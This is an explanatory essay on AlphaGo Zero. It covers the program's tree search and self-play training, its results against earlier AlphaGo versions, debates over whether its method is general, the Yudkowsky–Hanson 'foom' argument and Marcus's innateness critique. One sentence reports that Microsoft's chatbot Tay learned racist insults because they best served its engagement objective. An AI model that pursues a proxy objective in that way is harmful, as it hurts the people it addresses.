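# How far AlphaGo Zero's methods are specific to Go

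## How AlphaGo Zero learns to play Go

AlphaGo Zero is a computer program that plays the board game Go, announced in October 2017 by DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company. A year and a half earlier, the company's first Go program, AlphaGo, had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, starting from random moves and playing millions of games against itself, and within two days it was stronger than AlphaGo. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes in full how it works.

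DeepMind hoped that AlphaGo Zero's methods would be useful beyond Go. In the company's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) named protein folding and the search for new materials among the problems on which similar techniques might work. The computer scientist Satinder Singh, in a commentary quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), concluded that systems of this kind "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise". Sceptics reply that a board game with exact rules is unusually easy to learn in this way, and that even there the program needed millions of games and a highly customised set-up. Judging between these views requires a fairly exact picture of what the program does.

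### Go as a learning problem

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones never move, but a stone or connected group is removed when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it along the lines. Each player tries to control more of the board, counting both stones and the empty territory they enclose, and the game ends when both players pass or one resigns. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, puts a typical game at around 150 moves with around 250 choices at each, which makes a tree of roughly 10^360 positions, far too many for any computer to enumerate. The rules also don't reward a good move when a player makes it. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, stresses in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* episode that a player may give up stones in one corner to gain more elsewhere, and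 that nobody knows for certain who has won until close to the end.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with problems of this kind. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on the subject, describes an agent that is in a state, takes an action, and receives from its environment a new state and a number, the reward. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can. In Go, the state is the position, the action is a move, and the reward is zero until the game ends, when the winner gets +1 and the loser −1. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action in a state a probability of being chosen. The value of a position is the expected final result from there, so in Go it is between −1 and +1, and a value of 0.2 corresponds to winning 60 games in 100. Values depend on who is playing. If Black almost always wins from a position when two masters play,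 its value for Black is close to +1, but it may be close to 0 when two beginners play.

The difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out which moves led to the result. A win after 150 moves is a single piece of information, and some of the winner's moves were probably bad. A supervised learner avoids this problem by training on examples with the right answers attached, but someone has to supply those answers, which in Go come from expert games.

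### One cycle of training

AlphaGo Zero is built around a single neural network with adjustable weights θ. The network takes in a position s, together with the seven positions before it, and outputs a pair (p, v). The vector p gives a probability for each of 362 moves (the 361 points and the pass), and the number v estimates the value of the position for the player to move. Training starts tabula rasa, with random weights and no human examples, so both outputs are noise at first.

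Before every move of a training game, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) rather than simply playing the move that p favours. The search builds a tree of possible continuations step by step and spends more effort on the promising branches. Each pass of the search is called a simulation, and AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 per move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Every branch of the tree represents a move and stores three numbers: the probability P that the network gave the move, the number N of simulations that have gone through it, and the average value Q that those simulations returned.

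A simulation starts from the current position and follows one branch at a time down the tree until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. The network runs once on that position. Its p gives the probabilities for the new branches below, and the search passes its v back up the path, adding one to each branch's count N and updating its average Q with the new value. Go is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so a value that is good for Black at one level counts as equally bad for White at the next. Earlier Go programs judged a new position by playing a quick game from it to the end, called a rollout. AlphaGo Zero uses v instead, except when a simulation reaches a finished game, which the program scores by the rules.

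The choice of branch follows the PUCT formula. From position s, the simulation takes the move a with the highest

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)),

where the sum runs over all moves b from that position, so that it counts the visits made so far, and c is a constant that sets how adventurous the search is. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second is a bonus for moves that the network thought likely but the search has seldom tried.

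In an invented example of this balance, c is 1.5 and 100 simulations have passed through the position, so the square root is 10. Three moves have received visits. The remaining probability is spread thinly over hundreds of other points and does not matter here.

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 60 | 0.10 | 1.5 × 0.50 × 10 / 61 = 0.12 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.30 | 39 | 0.05 | 1.5 × 0.30 × 10 / 40 = 0.11 | 0.16 |
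| C | 0.05 | 1 | 0.15 | 1.5 × 0.05 × 10 / 2 = 0.38 | 0.53 |

The next simulation goes to C, by a wide margin, although the network rated A ten times as likely. C's average of 0.15 comes from a single evaluation and could easily be misleading, so the large bonus leads the search to test C again. The bonus shrinks quickly with more visits. If the next visit to C returns a value of −0.45, C's average drops to −0.15, its score falls to about 0.10, and the search goes back to A. If the average instead stays at 0.15, the search keeps choosing C until it has had about nine visits in all, then returns to A. The search therefore gives an unlikely move a few simulations, and many only if its results stay good. In training, the program also mixes random noise into the probabilities at the root of the tree, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search occasionally tries even moves the network rated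 very unlikely.

After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, π. If the search in the example had stopped at 100 visits, π would be 0.60 for A, 0.39 for B and 0.01 for C. A temperature setting can shift more of the probability to the most visited moves. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picks moves at random with probabilities proportional to their visit counts, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the most visited move.

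The game continues in this way, with the same network choosing moves for both sides, until it ends and the rules determine the winner. To save computation, the program resigns games that look clearly lost, but it plays one game in ten to the end to check that it isn't resigning games it could win. Every position then enters the training data with two targets: π, the result of the search at that position, and z, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 if that player lost.

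Training adjusts the weights so that the network's outputs come closer to these targets. The quantity it reduces, the loss, is

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error of the value. If v was 0.1 and the player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81. The second term measures how badly p matches π, the search's move probabilities. With the example's π and the network's original probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.05, it is about 0.92; its minimum, reached when p equals π, is about 0.72. The last term penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise its data. Its constant c is 0.0001 and is unrelated to the c in PUCT.

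Each training step uses 2,048 positions sampled at random from the most recent 500,000 games. After every 1,000 steps, the updated network plays 400 games against the best network so far. It takes over generating new games, 25,000 at a time, only if it wins more than 55% of those 400.

### Why the cycle makes the program stronger

AlphaGo Zero's network learns to imitate a search that the network itself guides. The network can improve despite this circularity because the search usually finds stronger moves than the network would choose alone. Silver and colleagues describe the procedure as a form of policy iteration, a classic algorithm that alternates between two steps. Policy evaluation estimates how good each position is under the current policy, and policy improvement uses those estimates to construct a better policy. The two steps then repeat with the new policy.

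*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states a guarantee for the exact form of the method, called the policy improvement theorem. If an agent knows the true values under its current policy and always takes the action that looks best by those values, it does at least as well from every state, and strictly better unless the old policy was already optimal. No computer can store true values for every position in Go, so AlphaGo Zero approximates both steps. To evaluate its policy, it plays games using the search and fits v to the results. To improve the policy, it uses the search to turn the network's p into π, which is usually much stronger. Training then moves the network's p towards π, so the next search begins roughly where the last one left off and can look further.

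*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020), by Jean-Bastien Grill and colleagues, gives a more exact reason why visit counts make a sensible improved policy, one that nobody had worked out when DeepMind designed the formula. The paper proves that the shares of visits track the policy that maximises average Q minus a penalty for straying from the network's p. The weight of the penalty shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of simulations, so the result is close to the network's first guess after a short search and depends more on the lookahead as the search gets longer.

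None of this restores the guarantee, because approximate values can mislead and too few simulations can do harm. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) points out that a policy that looks better by the search's own estimates need not be better in fact. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample with three moves worth 0, 0 and 1, to which the network assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Playing straight from the network scores 0.2 on average, but a search that uses two simulations to examine only the two likeliest moves, then plays the better one, scores 0. The same paper finds that AlphaZero, the successor program with essentially the same search, works well when simulations are plentiful. AlphaGo Zero had plenty, with 1,600 simulations to choose among at most 362 moves. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective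 Policy Improvement* (2023) gives the other condition, that the value estimates are accurate enough under the current policy.

At the start of training, the network's estimates are not accurate at all, but it can still learn because finished games need no estimate. The rules determine who won, so z is correct from the first game, even if both sides played at random. Positions near the end are the easiest to learn from, because with few moves left, the result depends more on the position and less on later play. Once v is roughly right for these positions, a search from slightly earlier ones can use those estimates, and accuracy can spread backwards through the game.

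The search also partly relieves the credit assignment problem. A simpler method, which the first AlphaGo used for some of its training, makes every move of a won game more likely and every move of a lost game less likely, however good or bad each move was. AlphaGo Zero's search instead gives the network a separate target for its choice of move in each position, regardless of who wins the game. The introduction to Jang's episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast overstates this advantage when it credits the search with a "strictly better action every single move", as the three-move counterexample shows. The search doesn't provide such targets for the value half of the network, which still has to learn from one result per game, averaged over many games.

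*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) observes that many methods after AlphaGo Zero change other parts of the system but still use search to produce the better policy that the network learns from.

### What the two training runs produced

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol first learned to predict human moves from about 30 million recorded positions, then improved by self-play (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). It also used separate networks for the policy and the value. Its search combined the value network's evaluations with the results of rollouts, and its networks received handcrafted features of the position as well as the stones.

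DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice from scratch. In the first run, which lasted about three days, the program played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that won in Seoul after several months of training. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 in a match played under the conditions of the Seoul games, with two hours of thinking time a side. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

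The record of that run also gives some hints of what the program learned and when. At three hours it went greedily after captures, much as human beginners do. By 19 hours its games showed a grasp of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. During training it also found standard corner sequences that professionals play, and it later dropped some of them for its own variations. It learned some skills in a different order from humans. Ladders, which are long capturing sequences that may run across the whole board, are among the first things a human learner meets, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only much later.

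For the second run, DeepMind doubled the network from 20 blocks to 40 and trained it for about 40 days and 29 million games. AlphaGo Zero then played AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017, and won by 89 games to 11. Silver and colleagues also held a tournament at five seconds a move and rated the players on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

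| Player | Hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 176 graphics processors | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | not stated | 3,055 |

The bottom row shows the fully trained network without search, playing whatever move has the highest p. It is rated 2,130 points below the full program, a little weaker than AlphaGo Fan and well short of the program that beat Lee Sedol. It is still remarkable that a network that looks no moves ahead comes so close to AlphaGo Fan, which ran a full search on 176 processors. Training evidently built a great deal of lookahead into the weights. But the superhuman player is the network and the search together, so anyone applying the method to another task has to ask whether the search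 can be used there too.

Ratings tend to be inflated when programs mostly play closely related programs, so the DeepMind team included the games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie the scale to human play. The gap between the top two rows, at least, agrees with the match result. A lead of 327 points predicts about 87 wins in 100 games, and AlphaGo Zero won 89.

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee clearly owes a good part of its margin to better network design, not only to self-play. In a separate experiment, the DeepMind team trained four networks on one fixed set of AlphaGo Zero's games and changed only the design. Replacing the older convolutional layers with a residual network, a design from image recognition in which each block's input also skips ahead to its output, raised playing strength by over 600 Elo. Merging the policy and value networks into one added around 600 more. These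 gains do not depend on leaving out human games. For comparison, the finished AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee, though the figures come from different tests and one cannot simply subtract them.

To test the effect of human data more cleanly, DeepMind trained a second network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to predict moves from KGS, an online Go server whose records are mostly of amateur games, and built a similar player around it. That player was better at first, but the self-taught player passed it within 24 hours. On a separate collection of professional games, the human-trained network still predicted the experts' moves more often, in 54.3% of positions against 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days. The self-taught network, whose training rewards judging who is ahead rather than imitating professionals, was better at predicting the winner, with a mean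 squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

This shows that imitation alone falls short, but not whether human games are useful as a starting point. The nearest evidence on that question is AlphaGo Zero's match with AlphaGo Master, which started from human data and then used the same learning algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero. Master lost heavily, so the human data gave it no apparent lasting advantage. But Master also used the handcrafted features and rollouts of AlphaGo Lee, so the two programs differed in three ways, and the match doesn't show which of them caused the loss.

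## What it means for a learning method to be general

The trained AlphaGo Zero program can only play Go, so when DeepMind suggested that its techniques might help with protein folding, the company meant its learning method. People who call that method general can mean at least four things, which differ in how much engineers may change when moving from one task to another.

| Claim | What may change between tasks | Test |
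|---|---|---|
| General network | Nothing; one set of trained weights serves every task | Freeze the weights and try the network on all the tasks |
| General program | Only the weights, through fresh training | Give the same code and settings the rules of each task, retrain, and compare the result with specialist systems |
| General algorithm | The inputs, outputs and settings as well | Let engineers rebuild these, keep the search and training loop, and see whether the system still reaches a high level |
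| General idea | Everything except the principle that search improves a policy and the policy guides the search | Remove either half of the loop and see whether performance falls |

For a given method, each claim in the table implies the ones below it but not the ones above. For example, success with rebuilt inputs and new settings doesn't show that the original program would have succeeded.

Neither AlphaGo Zero's network nor that of its successor, AlphaZero, is general. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The copies can't process each other's positions because their inputs differ. The Go network takes 17 grids of input, which mostly mark where each side's stones are, while the shogi network takes 362, to cover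 the different pieces and the captured ones. Another DeepMind system, IMPALA, came closer to a general network. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), it could learn 57 Atari video games and 30 three-dimensional levels, and practice at one seemed to help with others. But IMPALA doesn't use tree search, so its breadth isn't evidence about how general AlphaGo Zero's method is.

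AlphaZero has a much better claim to be a general program. It used the same network design and settings for chess, shogi and Go, except for the amount of random noise in the search, which the team scaled to the typical number of legal moves. Programmers still had to use the rules of each game to write an encoding of its positions and moves. AlphaZero passes the test if that work counts as stating the task rather than changing the program. That reading seems fairer, because the choice of encoding made little difference. When Silver and colleagues replaced the structured encoding of chess and shogi moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower and the final result almost identical. DeepMind tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings on Go and reported results for no other game, so that program was never put to this test.

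*A Single-Player Alpha Zero Implementation in 250 Lines of Python* adapts the general algorithm to tasks without an opponent. According to a comment in the code, users can substitute whatever type of network suits their problem. However, the program stops with an error if the actions are continuous, such as turning a steering wheel to any angle.

The general idea is the hardest of the four claims to refute, and it can easily become too broad to mean much. Quanta Magazine traces self-play back to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s and Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the 1990s. If any use of self-play counted as AlphaGo Zero's idea, the idea would be sixty years older than the program, and its successes would be little evidence of what DeepMind added. The test in the table therefore requires both halves of the loop. By the end of 2017 another group had used a similar loop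 to improve on the best programs for Hex, a board game about connecting opposite sides. That shows the idea didn't depend on DeepMind's code, although Hex is fairly close to Go. The Dwarkesh Podcast's episode with Jang discusses credit assignment in language models, which are much further from Go and may use more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a single attempt at a task.

### Whether the engineers count

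Under the looser claims of generality, people may still do much of the work of adapting a method to each task. To account for that work, François Chollet, a deep-learning researcher then at Google, distinguishes two abilities in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). One is handling situations new to the system, and the other is handling situations new to both the system and its developers. AlphaGo Zero shows the first whenever it meets an unfamiliar position, but not the second, because its developers knew that the task would be Go. If engineers must refit an algorithm for every task, part of its apparent generality comes from their work.

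Chollet also argues that we can infer little about a learner from great skill at one task, because developers can produce that skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited data. His example is a lookup table that finds the most similar situation on record and copies the action stored with it. He writes that with enough recorded situations, such a table could "solve" any video game.

The example does not fully apply to Go, because AlphaGo Zero has to handle positions it has never seen. Its first training run covered fewer than a billion positions, a tiny fraction of the game's tree, so nearly every position past the opening of a new match is new to the network. It has to judge each one from others that may differ in important ways. Chollet calls this local generalisation, which means coping with new cases of one known task. The victories over earlier versions of AlphaGo are evidence of local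 generalisation, but not of anything broader.

In the same 2019 paper, Chollet wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, AlphaGo and AlphaZero had found no application outside board games. Researchers were already trying to find some, and the *'AlphaGo' directory*, a bibliography kept by the writer Gwern Branwen, lists papers from 2018 on using tree search to explore graphs and label sequences. Chollet's remark was fair if "application" meant practical use, but uses in mathematics and algorithm design have appeared since.

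### A general method and a convenient problem

Plaat arranges the techniques behind game programs from specific to general, according to how directly they use the structure of the problem. Classic chess programs, which evaluate positions by rules that experts wrote for chess, are near the specific end, and programs that learn by self-play are near the general end. This scale measures how much a method assumes about a particular game, not how many problems have the features the method needs. A method that contains no knowledge of Go could still work only on problems much like Go.

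A commenter called Zvi, who writes from a background in board and card games, listed the features that make Go easy for this kind of learning. His list appeared under *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), a post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Go is deterministic, so a move always leads to the same next position. Both players see everything. The legal moves form a long but finite list, and the network can rate all of them. There is one well-defined way to win, with no goals in between. Finally, the board and the number of captured stones contain everything that matters for the rest of the game. (This last item is not quite true, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position, and that is one reason why the network also receives the previous seven.)

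The rules also make a perfect simulator, so a program can try any move without risk and know exactly what follows. Games are also fairly short. Quanta Magazine contrasts them with StarCraft II, a computer war game in which a match often takes thousands of moves.

Each of these features supports a particular part of AlphaGo Zero. The search keeps a visit count for every move it has considered, so the moves must form a list. It starts from the actual position, whereas a poker player has to allow for every hand the opponent might hold. It also runs 1,600 simulations per move, none of which requires a trial in the real world. Chelsea Finn, who was then training robot arms at Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine that simulators give a robot the basic physics but miss the details of touching surfaces, so a robot needs real-world practice to screw on a bottle cap. A program can try to learn its own simulator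 from experience, but Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, warned in the same article of a "huge difference" between a learned model and a perfect one when reality is complex.

Go's clear result matters just as much, because every value the network learns ultimately comes from the score of a finished game. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, shows what can happen with a poorer measure. Its objective was to engage people, and according to the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, it learned that racist insults did this best. Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day.

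The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol also relied on an archive of human games. AlphaGo Zero doesn't need the archive, but it still needs the other features. If anything, it depends on the simulator and the clear result more than AlphaGo did, since they are its only source of training data.

Within weeks of the announcement, Subbarao Kambhampati, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, called AlphaGo Zero narrow AI in ASU Now's *AI taught itself to beat us at our own game* (2017), because few real tasks allow unlimited self-play with a perfect simulator. He added that people have to manage with far fewer examples, which they interpret using background knowledge gathered over a lifetime. His objection is to the range of suitable problems, and AlphaGo Zero could still be fully general within that range. The range can also expand, because people can sometimes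 turn a problem into a game. Quanta Magazine gives the example of Foldit, an online game that scores players on the stability of the protein structures they fold. A machine could train on a similar score by trying to beat its own record.

When the method fails on a new task, the cause may be the method or the task, and the best way to find out which is to change one feature of the task at a time. Chess has all the features that make Go convenient for the method, so it tests only whether the method depends on something peculiar to Go. Backgammon introduces chance through dice, while poker introduces hidden information because players can't see each other's cards.

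Zvi expected the method to work for chess with almost no modification. Another commenter, gjm, doubted it. He expected conventional programs to win because they could search many more positions than a slow neural network, tactics tend to decide games on the small chessboard, and a quick count of the pieces already gives a good idea of who is ahead. Within two months, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading chess program. gjm replied with a rough estimate that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times the processing power, and said that Stockfish might have gained as much from the same hardware. He may have been right about which approach to chess is better, but the method had still learned the game to that level from its rules, which is what matters for its generality.

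### What Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about

Yudkowsky had been arguing with the economist Robin Hanson since 2008 about whether a single AI system could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Within days of DeepMind's announcement, he presented AlphaGo Zero as evidence that one could. His argument rests on several premises, and later evidence may support only some of them.

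AlphaGo Zero became stronger than its predecessors without using the openings and tactics that Go players had developed over centuries. Yudkowsky drew the boldest conclusion from this, that accumulated human knowledge is not the barrier to rapid progress that Hanson took it to be. If he is right, systems that learn without human data should match or beat systems trained on it in other fields too.

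Go is a weak test of this premise, because everything a player can discover about Go follows from its rules. AlphaGo Zero could recover human skill by playing, but that doesn't show that a system could do without what people know about the world. One commenter on the post pointed out that people who have never been to China know about it only from what others have said and written, and that a general AI would be in the same position. Yudkowsky anticipated this kind of reply. He asked his opponents to write down their assumption that the world contains many facts even a very fast thinker can't learn quickly, and to watch for evidence against it.

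Another premise is that a simple design works better than a collection of specialised parts. If so, AI systems with a much wider range than AlphaGo Zero should also be simple. DeepMind's experiment gives the premise some support, since merging AlphaGo's two networks into one raised playing strength.

Yudkowsky also stressed that one laboratory had pulled far ahead without a market of suppliers for the components, and that Go programs had gone from losing to every professional to far above human level in about two years. If these events are typical of AI development, leading laboratories should open up large leads, and abilities in other fields should rise just as abruptly. He offered Google's special chips and DeepMind's own expertise as possible explanations for the company's lead. If the chips were responsible, the lead is better evidence of DeepMind's resources than of its program's design.

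He argued that if progress had to be slow and specific to each field, even a narrow program like AlphaGo Zero should not have improved as it did. He did not claim that the program was a general AI.

Hanson accepted that AlphaGo Zero was a real achievement but thought it was little evidence that one system could outdo everyone else across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. Single fields had long seen fast progress while average progress was slow. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another of computer science's many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Software that does many jobs combines such tools in complicated ways, and managing the combination is most of the difficulty. If Hanson is right, each new tool will cover a limited range and the broadest systems will be complex. He wrote that the complexity of such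 systems is the best evidence on the question. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that he could also change his mind if he saw big, lumpy innovations that make a large difference to a system's performance.

This reply probably gives AlphaGo Zero too little weight. DeepMind arrived at it largely by removing parts of AlphaGo, and the simpler program was stronger, which would be surprising if most of the value lay in accumulated detail. But this is a single case, and the years in which nobody found such a simplification are evidence on the other side. Yudkowsky and Hanson were also partly talking about different things, since Yudkowsky reasoned from an algorithm that might master many tasks one at a time, while Hanson was asking about one system that could do them all.

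Large language models have since provided a test that neither man was considering. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 essay that scores their predictions, counts AlphaGo Zero as some evidence for Yudkowsky on the question of knowledge. As evidence on the other side, it cites DeepMind's StarCraft II program, which needed human games to get started, and above all GPT-4, which was trained on a significant fraction of everything people have written. The language models look better for Yudkowsky on the question of design. GPT-3 is mostly one large network of a standard type, and Daniel Kokotajlo, in a later comment on Yudkowsky's post, observed that it beat all sorts of specialised algorithms without any further training on their tasks. Like AlphaGo Zero, these models have a simple design, but they rely on human knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero did not use.

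Even the point about design is not a clear win. The essay's author searched the debate and found no unambiguous prediction that simple designs would work across many fields. He or she also cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3, which is close to how Hanson expected progress to happen. On knowledge, the author withheld judgment because the answer depended on whether language models or programs like AlphaGo Zero would matter more for general intelligence. In late 2026 the broadest AI systems are language models that learn first from human text, which favours Hanson by that test.

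## What AlphaGo Zero was told about Go, and what happened when it was removed

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but its designers still built some facts about Go into it. Whether the charge of a "highly customised" set-up is fair depends on how many such facts there were and how much the program needed them. Silver and colleagues listed these facts when they published their results, and within two months DeepMind had removed some of them and trained the program again.

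### The designers' inventory

Silver and colleagues list four pieces of knowledge about Go that someone would have to replace before AlphaGo Zero could learn a different game.

AlphaGo Zero has the exact rules of Go. Its search uses them to list the legal moves in a position, work out the board after each one, and score finished games. A cut-off stops games at 722 moves, twice the number of points on the board.

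AlphaGo Zero scores games by the Tromp-Taylor rules, a formal version of Go's scoring that gives a definite result for any final position. Human players' scoring methods do not work if a game stops before the borders between territories are settled, which is likely when both sides play at random. DeepMind scored the matches against other programs by Chinese rules.

The network's input is a 19 by 19 image with the same layout as the board, so the network doesn't have to learn which points are next to each other.

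The last item is symmetry. Rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't affect play, so every position has eight equivalent versions, and AlphaGo Zero trains on all of them. During a search, the program also gives the network each new position in a randomly chosen orientation, which averages out some of the network's errors. Swapping the colours makes no difference either, apart from komi, the points White receives as compensation for moving second. The program therefore always presents the board from the point of view of the player to move.

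Most of what AlphaGo Zero was told only defines the task, and none of it is strategy. Symmetry comes closest to a hint about how to play, and a beginner can easily see it. Every earlier Go program had a built-in rule against filling in its own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. AlphaGo Zero was allowed to play such moves and had to learn from the results of its games that they are usually bad.

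Conventional chess programs are heavily customised for chess. Silver and colleagues' paper on AlphaZero describes how Stockfish evaluates a position by adding up handcrafted features, including material, pawn structure and king safety. Stockfish also uses chess knowledge to select which lines to search deeply and which to cut short. It has a book of opening moves and a table of perfect play for every position with six pieces or fewer.

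### What the inventory leaves out

Silver and colleagues' list of the facts about Go given to AlphaGo Zero doesn't cover engineering choices that happen to suit Go. The clearest example, which they mention just after the list, is that they tuned the search's constants by Gaussian process optimisation. This method plays games with a few settings, fits a smooth curve to the win rates, estimates how uncertain that curve is, and then tries the setting with the largest expected improvement. DeepMind tuned the search for the three-day run using a network from a preliminary run, and retuned it for the 40-day run using the network from the three-day run. Both runs started from random weights, but their search settings already contained information from earlier training on Go.

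*Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports that two rounds of such tuning before the match with Lee Sedol raised the win rate against the untuned program from 50% to 63.2% and 64.4%, or by about 100 Elo each time. The fast players that generated training games gained between 129 and 300 Elo. The best settings were far from those that engineers had picked by hand, and they often depended on one another, so adjusting one at a time would have missed them. No comparable figures exist for AlphaGo Zero, but tuning can't explain much of its lead over AlphaGo Lee, because DeepMind had tuned AlphaGo Lee in the same way.

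The tuning also helped simplify the program. The optimiser set the relative weight of rollouts and the value network, and it shifted towards the network with each new version. The team eventually dropped rollouts.

AlphaGo Zero's network also suits Go. Its layers are mostly convolutions, small filters that cover three points by three and apply the same weights everywhere on the board. The final version of the AlphaZero paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, December 2018), gives two reasons why convolutions suit the game. The rules of Go are the same at every point, so a pattern that the network learns in one corner is useful in the others. The rules also depend on liberties, the empty points next to a group, which a small filter can detect.

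*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) attributes a known weakness of AlphaZero-type programs to convolution. These programs can misjudge groups of stones that form a large circle, because recognizing the circle requires information from across the board. To address this, the paper combines convolution with layers from the transformer, the type of network behind language models, in which every point can influence every other directly.

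Go also makes training easier because every game ends in a win or a loss. Komi includes half a point, which rules out draws, and AlphaGo Zero was designed to estimate only the chance of winning.

### Marcus's case against the blank slate

The psychologist Gary Marcus thought DeepMind's phrase *tabula rasa*, or blank slate, was badly misleading. His paper *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) treats the abilities of any mind or machine as the product of four things: innate algorithms, innate forms of representation, innate knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have only experience and some minimal rule for learning from it. AlphaGo Zero's programmers also gave it convolution, the structure of the board, the rules, and tree search, which it didn't learn from data. The people who made these choices knew Go well. One of them was Fan Hui, the European champion,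 and ten had worked on the first AlphaGo.

Marcus compares AlphaGo Zero with an earlier DeepMind system that learned to play Atari video games. That system received only the screen pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves. It had no built-in rules, symmetries or tree search, so it was closer to a blank slate. Marcus argues that if it could not have mastered Go, then AlphaGo Zero owes part of its success to the extra structure. He suspected that DeepMind had tried the Atari system on Go and kept quiet about its failure, but he offered no evidence. His conclusion doesn't depend on that suspicion, because DeepMind built the search into AlphaGo Zero, and the trained program loses more than 2,000 Elo without it.

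Neither tree search nor convolution is specific to Go. Convolution came to Go from image recognition, and it assumes only that nearby inputs are related and that patterns can recur in different places. Tree search assumes that a program can work out the consequences of a move before making it. These assumptions limit the method to certain problems, of which Go is only one.

Marcus would accept most of this. He wrote that AlphaGo Zero's mechanisms may well be enough for superhuman play in deterministic, two-player, zero-sum games with perfect information. He doubted they would be enough elsewhere, and expected other kinds of task to need other innate structures. He wanted to persuade researchers to build in more structure, and saw AlphaGo Zero as a good example of why they should. His argument is convincing against the claim that AlphaGo Zero began as a literal blank slate, but it gives little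 support to the charge that the program was customised for Go in particular.

He also wrote that he would be astonished if a version without convolution or an equivalent could play as well after a comparable amount of training. *AlphaViT* (2024) describes AlphaZero-style agents built on transformers. With deep enough networks, they came close to AlphaZero's strength and surpassed it in Othello, but they needed far more parameters, and the experiments did not include full-sized Go. Convolution seems to be efficient for board games but not essential.

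### AlphaZero as an experiment

DeepMind's own test was AlphaZero, which differs from AlphaGo Zero in four main ways.

AlphaZero doesn't use symmetry in training or search. Marcus had pointed out that DeepMind left the symmetries out for chess, where they don't hold, and considered this another human decision about a particular game, but DeepMind left them out for Go too.

AlphaZero reused AlphaGo Zero's search settings without tuning them for each game. In Go it therefore still benefited from the earlier tuning, but in chess and shogi it played with constants that engineers had optimised for Go.

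The third change removed the 400-game test that a new network had to pass in AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero continually updates a single network and always uses the latest version to generate the next games.

AlphaZero predicts the expected result rather than the chance of winning, and counts a draw as 0, halfway between a loss and a win.

AlphaZero kept most of the rest of the method, including the exact rules, the grid-shaped input, the convolutional network, the search and the loss function, although it ran 800 simulations per move in training instead of 1,600. DeepMind's engineers still had to write or set several things for each game.

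| | Go | Chess | Shogi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grids in the input | 17 | 119 | 362 |
| Moves the network can express | 362 | 4,672 | 11,259 |
| Noise parameter | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Games that run too long | scored as they stand | drawn | drawn |

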